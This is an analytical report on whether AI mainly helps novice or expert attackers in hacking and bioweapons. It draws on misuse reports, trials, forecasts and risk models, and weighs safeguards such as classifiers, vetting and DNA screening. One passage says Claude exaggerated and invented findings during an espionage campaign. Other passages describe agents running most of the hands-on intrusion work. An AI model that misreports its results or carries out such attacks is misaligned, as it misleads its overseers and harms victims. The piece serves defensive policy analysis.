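Anthropic seems to have had evidence of this kind about North Koreans who used false identities to get remote programming jobs and earn money for the regime. It published simulated examples of their prompts. In one, the user asks how to use Outlook, and in another, what an emoticon means. But some other examples concern fairly advanced software, and a competent programmer might well ask those questions too.

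North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, and Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this bottleneck. If that's right, AI has enabled people to do the job who couldn't have done it before. But the report doesn't show that the number of workers rose, or that the workers it describes were new to the scheme. Most of their requests concerned ordinary web development, so the case resembles the productivity studies more than it resembles hacking.

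Another case in the report fits the second reading better. One criminal used Claude Code in a data-theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped decide how to get into networks and which data to take. But the criminal had given it a file of their own preferred methods, which suggests they already knew a lot about hacking. Claude mainly helped by letting one person do the work of a team.

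### State hackers who handed over the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group whose skill is much less in doubt. Anthropic called the group well resourced and professionally coordinated. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. It had built a system that ran many copies of Claude Code at once, and AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

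In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise a couple of dozen sequences at once. A group like this could presumably have carried out similar attacks without AI, so AI mostly added speed and scale.

The operators still had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. A novice would soon find out that the login details didn't work, but might not realise that the information was already public.

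Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups could soon attempt attacks on this scale. The Chinese group had mostly used freely available hacking tools, so only the software connecting those tools to Claude was hard to copy. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that anyone could download software that did much of the same job, and that at least two of the attackers Anthropic had investigated used such software. This is better evidence than most of the individual cases that attacks now require less skill, because it doesn't depend on guessing what one attacker knew.

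### Who the attackers of 2026 were

The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of its conclusions is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". But in most of the main hacking cases, there is some evidence that the attackers had relevant experience.

| Attackers | Evidence about their skill | What the AI did | Scale |
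|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Methods and targets matched those of a known espionage group | Built, ran and repaired their hacking tools | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Links to established criminals, but some careless mistakes | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Data from about 200 customers of one software company |
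| Chinese-speaking group including two students | Computing degrees under way; one student had been an intern at a security company | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted |
| One French-speaking political activist | Worked alone; no training or earlier attacks described | Helped exploit flaws and build a search engine for stolen data | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |

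The activist is the most likely example of a new attacker. This person got into a third of their targets and exploited a flaw that nobody had documented. But Anthropic seems to have inferred low skill largely from the type of attacker, and someone who works alone for a political cause can still be an expert. The activist had also made a specialised tool for finding other people's access keys to AI models, which suggests some programming ability unless AI wrote the tool as well.

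The students were not novices either, and resemble the "technical participants" in RAND's trial. In one month, their group's automated search produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment. Finding such flaws is normally work for specialists. AI may therefore be closing the gap between partly trained people and experts, even if it does less for complete beginners.

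The ShinyHunters cases make it harder to separate the two readings. According to Anthropic, people carrying out this kind of theft often gave the AI a general goal and may not have understood the systems they were breaking into. They were probably experienced criminals, but AI let them attack systems they knew little about. In one case, the attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

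### Skill and danger in 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a larger dataset of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm.

Technical skill was one component of the score, and its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28. Differences in skill therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other components, so on this measure a skilled attacker was only slightly more worrying than an unskilled one.

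The weak correlation between skill and danger is what we would expect if AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, but there is no figure from before AI to compare it with. The score also measures how concerning an account is, not whether its attacks succeeded. The way accounts were selected may have weakened the correlation too. If investigators notice people who are either highly skilled or doing something dangerous, they miss the many unskilled people who achieve very little, and leaving those people out makes skill and danger look less closely related than they are.

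The changes over time are more informative. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or middling skill using AI during live attacks, whereas earlier such people had mostly used it to prepare. This supports the first reading fairly directly. But, as the researchers acknowledge, better detection may explain part of the rise, and a monthly count at each skill level would show the change more clearly. Using AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network was still rare, at 54 of the 832 accounts.

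### More attacks on familiar weaknesses

Some of the main evidence for the second reading comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), reports the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses. According to Martin, the post also says that the tools the AI agents use give a typical attacker no new capability.

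That point concerns the ordinary hacking tools that the agents use, which a typical attacker could already get. The NCSC did credit the software that runs the agents with "an uplift in capability", because it works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly, learns immediately from failures and costs little. A beginner could already have downloaded the ordinary tools but might not have known how to use them. An agent that can use them could make that person much more dangerous, even without exploiting any new weaknesses.

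The NCSC's findings are therefore better evidence about the attacks than about the attackers' skill. Novices and professionals would both be likely to use familiar weaknesses that still worked. An attacker's choice of software doesn't establish their skill either, since the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the agent software that currently attracts the most attention.

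The NCSC's findings also differ from some of Anthropic's cases, in which attackers did find unknown flaws. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, while the NCSC described incidents reported by organisations in many sectors. The NCSC's account therefore probably gives a better picture of the typical attack, while Anthropic's probably better shows what the more capable attackers can do.

We should also be cautious about the size of the rise. The agents are noisy and easy to detect, so security teams may notice a larger share of their attacks than of attacks by careful humans. The rise is also very recent. In late September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen exploitation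 increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Reports of incidents may have taken weeks to reach the agency, or the earlier statements may have used a stricter test by comparing attacks with an exceptional surge in software flaws.

The NCSC's wider view is mostly about existing attackers. Its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale. The NCSC had earlier forecast that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial or open models. Part of that forecast may be out of date, since by September 2026 Anthropic thought that state and criminal attackers differed more in their goals than in their sophistication.

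### Weapons engineers and working biologists

Outside hacking, there is clearer evidence that the people misusing AI already had relevant skills. The September 2026 report includes six cases linked to conventional weapons. In the four that involved developing weapons, Anthropic found that the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. They used Claude mainly to write the software.

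A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers while working on guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

In cases like this, AI fills a gap in an expert's skills. The engineers gained most in programming, where they seem to have been short of skilled people. Specialists testing Mythos Preview similarly found that it helped most in the areas the user knew least about. But a beginner given the engineers' software would not have had a rocket to use it in. AI can therefore supply knowledge that a team lacks and still mainly benefit people who are already capable.

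Anthropic's five biology cases all involved working scientists, and the company doesn't claim any of them intended harm. Their research was dual-use, meaning it could help develop either medicines or weapons. Anthropic was concerned partly because the users had hidden where they were or what they were working on, and partly because some of the work had links to military or state institutions.

The AI's contribution varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on bird flu. Safeguards limited this person to Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judged the help limited and mostly clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. This would save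 a trained scientist a lot of time, but much work remains between a grant application and a laboratory result.

None of these cases shows that anyone made a biological weapon, with or without AI. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic doesn't go that far, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

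Novices may be attempting misuse even though none appear among the five cases. Anthropic found some of the users in those cases after they evaded its regional restrictions, and it also searched a month of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. That search turned up about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search of research institutions will mostly find trained researchers. Anthropic's biology filters are also designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and a novice blocked at the first question leaves little to report.

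### Who gets caught, and who gets counted

An AI company sees only its own users. Skilled attackers may be better at staying out of its records, for example by running a freely available model on their own computers. One of the weapons researchers in China used a privately hosted model alongside Claude. A platform for biologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's records could miss some of the most worrying requests.

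Companies also probably catch careless people more often. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, left the address of their own server exposed. If novices are more careless, they will be overrepresented in the known cases. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, and the company catches 40% of the novices and 10% of the experts. Novices would then make up 80% of the known cases. But experts can also be overrepresented, because investigators may spend more time on state-backed groups and choose the most impressive cases to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report aren't typical.

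The number of accounts can differ from the number of people using them. The account behind the grant application belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, while a small team of Russian drone developers had nine accounts. Some attackers used access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so their activity appeared under those customers' names.

Another reason chatbot conversations are an unreliable guide to skill is that attackers lie in them. The Chinese espionage group told Claude that its operators worked for legitimate security companies. An expert may also ask a basic question to save time, and a beginner can paste in expert-sounding text.

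The most basic problem is the lack of a control group. Anthropic can observe what an attacker does with AI, but not what the same person would have done without it. When it says that a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, it is making an estimate. Its investigators know a lot about past attacks, so the estimate is worth something, but nobody can check it. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, since reports of serious misuse are embarrassing but can make its models look powerful and its security team effective.

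### Telling new attackers from busier old ones

Researchers can't tell which of the two readings is right from the total number of attacks. If 100 attackers each carry out 10 attacks a month, there are 1,000 attacks a month. That total doubles if another 100 people join them at the same rate or if the original 100 work twice as fast. To know which has happened, researchers need to count the separate attackers and find out how many of them are new.

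Investigators can sometimes link attacks to the same people through reused servers, payment accounts or names on criminal forums. If newcomers are behind the rise, a growing share of attackers should have no earlier record, whereas if established attackers are just busier, most of the extra attacks should trace back to people investigators already knew. But AI is making these links harder to find, so an established attacker with new tools could easily be mistaken for a newcomer. Anthropic warned in 2025 that code written by AI carries fewer clues about its author, and the suspected Russian spies had agents that rebuilt their malware whenever security software detected it.

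Court records may show what a person had studied, where they had worked and whether they had attacked anyone before they used AI. But cases take years to reach court, and they cover only people the police catch. Old forum posts and code could provide similar evidence sooner. Ideally, reviewers would use this material to rate each person's earlier skill without knowing how successful their AI-assisted attacks were.

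Account bans could serve as a rough experiment, like the software failures in the call-centre study. An attacker who stops after losing access probably depended on AI, while one who continues more slowly had skills of their own. But banned users find other ways in. The operator of the platform for biologists was back within days of a ban, so AI companies would have to share data to tell who had really lost access.

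AI companies could also investigate a random sample of the accounts their systems flag, instead of publishing mainly the most striking cases. If they reported each month how many people were at each skill level, how many were new, and how many real victims each group had, outsiders could see whether novices were becoming successful attackers or just using AI in greater numbers.

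## Who becomes dangerous under each pattern

The risk from a group of people depends on how many of them there are, what share try to cause harm, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Trials of AI assistance mostly measure how often people succeed. Greatly raising novices' success rate adds little risk if hardly any of them would try to cause harm. Even a small increase for experts can add a lot of risk if each of their successes does much more damage.

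To turn a trial's result into extra successes, multiply the group's point gain by its number of attempts.

### Why long projects favour strong attackers

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the large number of people with few resources or the small number with extensive resources. Their subtitle names biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments, roughly amateurs, trained insiders and states. In their *risk chain* model, an attacker must complete a series of independent steps, from forming the intent to releasing something harmful. The chance of completing each step follows an S-shaped curve, rising from near zero for the least powerful attackers to near certainty for the most powerful. The number of attackers falls steeply as power rises.

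Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack occurred, a powerful attacker would probably be responsible, even though there are far more weak ones. But as the number of steps in an attack falls, weaker attackers quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 amateurs for every well-resourced team, and that an amateur passes each step 30% of the time and a team 90%. If the project has ten steps, the team would average about 59 successes for each one by all the amateurs combined. If it has three steps, the amateurs would average about 37 successes for each one by the team. An AI agent that did seven of the ten steps equally well for everyone would therefore make amateurs the main concern.

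When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit attackers. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is so much harder than the rest that only well-resourced attackers matter. That step is finding out how a newly designed organism would spread in the real world. Montague puts it at tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and thinks AI can't help much because the necessary data don't exist. (Montague also describes Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that weak attackers make up most of the danger, which is nearly the reverse of their main result.)

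Montague's figures are based on judgement rather than measurement, and the argument applies only to new organisms that could cause a global catastrophe. Montague considers known diseases less dangerous because doctors have experience with them and already have tests and treatments. But a known disease could still kill very many people, and this is the kind of attack people worry about most from novices.

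### An invented example

Suppose 10 million people have some scientific schooling and 30,000 are experts, and one person in a million in each group tries to cause mass harm in a given year. Novices would then make 10 attempts a year and experts 0.03, or about one every 33 years. These numbers are invented, though the success rates are close to those in the earlier example of a ten-step task.

| Assumptions | Expected successes a year, novices | Expected successes a year, experts |
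|---|---|---|
| No AI: novices succeed 0.1% of the time, experts 35% | 0.010 | 0.0105 |
| AI raises novices to 3% and experts to 60% | 0.30 | 0.018 |
| AI raises novices to only 0.2% and experts to 60% | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Novices at 3%, experts at 60% and ten times as willing | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Novices at 0.2%, experts at 60% and ten times as willing | 0.020 | 0.18 |

Without AI, novices and experts pose about the same risk. If AI raises novices' success rate to 3%, novices pose about 17 times as much risk as experts, even though experts' success rate rises by 25 percentage points and novices' by less than 3. If novices' success rate reaches only 0.2%, the two groups still pose about the same risk.

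How often people try affects the comparison only if the rate differs between novices and experts. If one person in 100,000 in each group tried instead of one in a million, both groups would pose ten times the risk. But if experts were more than 17 times as likely to try as novices, they would pose the greater risk even with novices at 3%.

Harm per success affects the comparison in the same way. A novice might at best copy something known, while an expert might make something more harmful or release it more effectively. If an expert's success did 100 times as much damage as a novice's, the experts' expected harm would be six times the novices', even if novices succeeded 3% of the time.

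Experts' success rate matters less because it can't rise very far. With 0.03 attempts a year, experts could average at most 0.03 successes a year, even if AI made every attempt succeed. For AI to make experts a much greater risk than that, it would have to lead more of them to try, let each of them try more often or make their successes more harmful. Trials that measure only how often experts succeed would miss these three effects.

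The answer therefore depends mostly on novices' success rate with AI, experts' relative willingness and the relative harm. Of these, researchers can measure only the success rate in a trial, and such a low rate is hard to measure. In a trial like Active Site's, with 77 people using AI, a true rate of 3% would produce two or three successes on average, but none about one time in ten. A true rate of 0.2% would usually produce none. One trial of this size could therefore easily fail to distinguish these rates, even though the difference would determine which group is the greater risk.

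### A published estimate

Righetti (2025) makes a similar calculation in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, using numbers based on population data, past cases, interviews and a survey. The report covers only attacks by one to five people without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation. It compares today's risk with the risk in a hypothetical future where AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people plan an attack.

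| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI |
| Could make the virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Viruses made per 1,000 years, without AI | 9 | 6 | 2 |
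| Viruses made per 1,000 years, with AI | 18 | 132 | 40 |

The last two rows are products of the numbers above them. They leave out Righetti's allowances for people who are caught or stopped and for attacks that don't cause an epidemic.

On these figures, PhD biologists are the largest source of risk without AI, and graduates are by far the largest with it. Yet the biologists gain 20 percentage points from AI and the graduates only 10. Measured by point gains, this pattern is amplifying, but most of the added risk comes from the less skilled graduates because there are so many more of them. Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI doubles the share of less trained people who try. Without that assumption, the graduates would still make nearly four times as many viruses as the biologists.

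Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic (at least 10,000 deaths) caused by such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1% with AI. The uncertainty is very large, with overlapping 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work, and their median estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

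The hypothetical AI also helps more than any laboratory trial has yet shown. The Active Site trial found no sign of a 10-point gain from mid-2025 models, even on simpler tasks. The estimate is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than as a forecast for current models. Righetti thinks there is good evidence on how many people have the relevant training and money, but poor evidence on how many could make a virus and how many would try. Intelligence agencies may know more about who would try, but outsiders can't check.

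### Giving up early

Righetti also estimates how long would-be attackers keep going, using past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters. Of those who put in at least a month of work, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The share roughly halves each time the required effort doubles.

AI that saves time could therefore increase risk even if it didn't raise the success rate of people who persist. If it shortened a one-year project to three months, four times as many people would persist long enough to finish. The time savings that PhD-level biologists reported with Anthropic's models might matter for this reason, although they were only writing plans.

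Novices probably benefit most from faster progress, because they have more to learn and more chances to give up. But this estimate draws heavily on bombings and shootings, which take much less patience than biological attacks. People who choose a biological attack may be unusually persistent, or they may switch to an easier weapon sooner.

### The case for watching experts first

One response to the Active Site trial was that novices are the wrong group to study. Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they should be able to use a new model's abilities first. By the time a trial finds that novices can complete a dangerous project, experts may have had the same help for years. A developer that waited for that result before adding safeguards would then act too late.

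Two past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes included people with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, was a senior government biodefence researcher. The most worrying user may be someone with partial training who is stuck on one problem, because AI could solve that problem long before it could guide a beginner through the whole project.

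The main reply is that there are few experts. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the chance, a country of 300 million has about 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs include on average 0.2. Experts are also easier to watch, since many work with colleagues in registered laboratories. They also have careers to lose. Some could already do serious harm without AI, which limits how much it can add.

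These replies concern how much risk experts pose and don't show that novices benefit first. An expert trial could still give useful early warning even if most of the eventual risk came from novices. But the evidence that experts always gain first is weak. In the controlled hacking trials, less skilled people gained from chatbots that did little for professionals. In OpenAI's early biology trial, experts gained more than novices, but the difference wasn't significant. Experts seem most likely to gain first on problems where the AI often makes mistakes that someone has to catch.

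We also can't tell from the past cases who will be dangerous in future. Before AI, only people with training could get far with a biological weapon, so we would expect the known attackers to have been trained. If AI removes that barrier, the next attackers could be untrained. And the anthrax letters show that an expert with access to materials may not need AI.

### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

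Forecasters treated the Active Site result as real but limited evidence about the risk of a disaster. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet and 27% of those with AI would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% with only the internet and 5.2% with AI.

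Virologists gave the highest estimates, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. This might mean experts underestimate how hard their work is for beginners. But the groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

Participants also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

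The small change makes sense if much of the risk has nothing to do with novices. Parry and colleagues asked people to estimate the risk given different possible results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. These estimates fit a fixed risk of about 0.2%, plus roughly 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of novice success. On that reading, only about a third of the risk at a 5% success rate depends on what novices can do, and the rest would come from accidents, states, experts and other causes.

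This is a rough calculation from group medians, and individual forecasters may have reasoned differently. The middle half of their original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Estimates were much closer together in the second survey, perhaps partly because participants had seen one another's answers, which can produce agreement without improving accuracy.

After learning the results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those numbers may be too low if bad advice was a large part of why novices failed in 2025, since newer models make fewer of those mistakes. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has also improved faster on written tests than most forecasters expected.

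### When attackers can strike repeatedly

The calculation is different for hacking because attackers can retry many times and can profit from crime. Skilled hackers can therefore account for most of the added harm even if AI makes them no more likely to succeed.

Skilled criminals can account for most of the new harm from AI even if AI raises only unskilled people's success rate. Suppose that in one month, 1,000 skilled criminals each carry out 10 attacks and succeed half the time, for 5,000 successes, while 10,000 unskilled people each try once and succeed 1% of the time, for 100. If AI doubles the number of attacks each skilled criminal can run and raises the unskilled group's success rate to 20%, the skilled criminals gain 5,000 successes and the unskilled group gains 1,900.

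AI agents could reverse this. If each unskilled person could also run 10 attacks a month, that group would succeed 20,000 times, twice as often as the skilled criminals. Novices' ability to run many attacks at once, which trials with a single target per participant can't measure, may therefore matter as much as their ability to complete one.

Successful attacks also vary widely in how much harm they do, which a count of attacks doesn't show. Breaking into 1,000 badly protected small businesses may do less damage than shutting down one electricity grid. The worst damage may require choosing the right target and staying hidden. If novices can't get an AI agent to do that well, experts and states could remain the main source of catastrophic risk while novices cause most incidents.

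### Two kinds of capability threshold

AI developers' safety policies address both worries, with separate thresholds for help to people with little training and help to experts. Anthropic's current policy, from July 2026, still has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses a second threshold, for new kinds of weapon, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and a pool of perhaps a few hundred such specialists.

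Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover significant help to groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, because they made such teams more productive in general. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May to match the threat it was worried about. It now depends on whether AI removes the main obstacle, a shortage of people with rare expertise, rather than whether it saves a team time. The new version also covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, whereas the old one required far more damage.

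OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without a person. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework instead classifies attackers by their resources. A model reaches its alert level if it gives people or groups with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale.

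Neither of Anthropic's thresholds clearly covers a PhD-level biologist working alone on a known weapon. A model might help that person a great deal even if it is too hard for a graduate to use and can't replace a leading specialist. People who want more expert trials worry about roughly this group. The gap makes little practical difference at present because Anthropic applies the safeguards for known weapons even when it isn't sure a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed it, and was also unsure how much the model might speed up attackers who already had expertise.

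### Safeguards for different attackers

Blocking dangerous requests from the general public does the most good if AI mainly helps novices. In the invented example with novices at 3%, they average 0.3 successes a year with AI and 0.01 without it, so nearly all of their risk comes from AI. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten would-be attackers from getting any help, the novices' average would fall to about 0.04. Experts average 0.018 with AI and 0.0105 without it, so even a perfect block would remove less than half of their risk.

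Anthropic's main safeguard of this kind is a set of *classifiers*, separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. The people who get past them are unlikely to be typical novices, since finding a way round takes skill or patience. Blocking doesn't work on models that people can download and run themselves, so it delays novices' access to a given ability until downloadable models have it too. Other defences have to be ready by then.

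Biologists and security researchers need some of the help that classifiers block, so developers exempt users they have vetted. Those who qualify are the experts an amplifying AI would help most. Anthropic earlier planned to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. That would probably keep out most impostors, but a biodefence researcher with a secret grievance could pass. Vetting the account holder also isn't enough if other people use the account, as happened with the reseller in Anthropic's biology cases. Developers could reduce both problems by giving trusted users access only to what their work requires and continuing to monitor their use.

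For hacking, Anthropic used a stricter form of trusted access. It kept Mythos Preview off general release because the model can find and exploit software flaws, and gave it to organisations that maintain important software. This gives defenders a head start on fixing those flaws, but only until attackers have a similar model.

A well-resourced team could also steal the model and run it without safeguards, and better classifiers would not stop them. Anthropic therefore recommends that when a model crosses the threshold for new weapons, its developer protect it against much more capable thieves.

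Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model the customer used, including one they run at home. It should stop more novices than experts, because an expert is more likely to have a legitimate reason for an order. Some companies don't screen, and Righetti warns that future AI could help people avoid screening. But Sandberg and Nelson's finding about the hardest step suggests that one reliable physical barrier could stop people even if AI has made every other step easy.

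If experts are the main worry, laboratories can do more than AI companies. They can screen the people they hire, require two people for the most dangerous work, keep track of stored samples and make it easy to report a colleague who seems to be in trouble. These measures address the risk that experts pose without AI, which is more than half of their total risk in the invented example, but they don't affect novices working outside laboratories.

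People who disagree about who is dangerous also disagree about which of these safeguards to fund. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes most of the catastrophic risk to attackers who don't work for a state, and so favours DNA screening, AI safeguards and more intelligence work to find and disrupt plots. Montague thinks only large, well-funded programmes matter. On that view, restricting access for large numbers of people does more harm than good, and governments should look for the big research efforts that such a programme would need. Both views support intelligence work, but agencies would look for a few isolated people under the first and large facilities under the second.

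Governments can deter other states by threatening retaliation, because states have territory and leaders to protect. The threat works less well if nobody can prove who was responsible, or if the attacker expects to die. It also can't prevent accidents. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes more than 80% of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised releases, though it describes its estimates as very uncertain and based largely on intuition. If that figure is right, inspections and safer laboratories would do more than deterrence.

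In cybersecurity, fixing known flaws faster is useful whether AI helps novices or experts more. It protects against both novices' agents and professional gangs when they rely on known flaws, as most of the attackers in the UK's recent reports did. It does less against skilled groups that find flaws nobody else knows about, so organisations also need to detect intruders quickly and limit how far they can get. Small organisations without security staff may be slowest to install fixes, which would leave them most exposed if AI brings in large numbers of new attackers.
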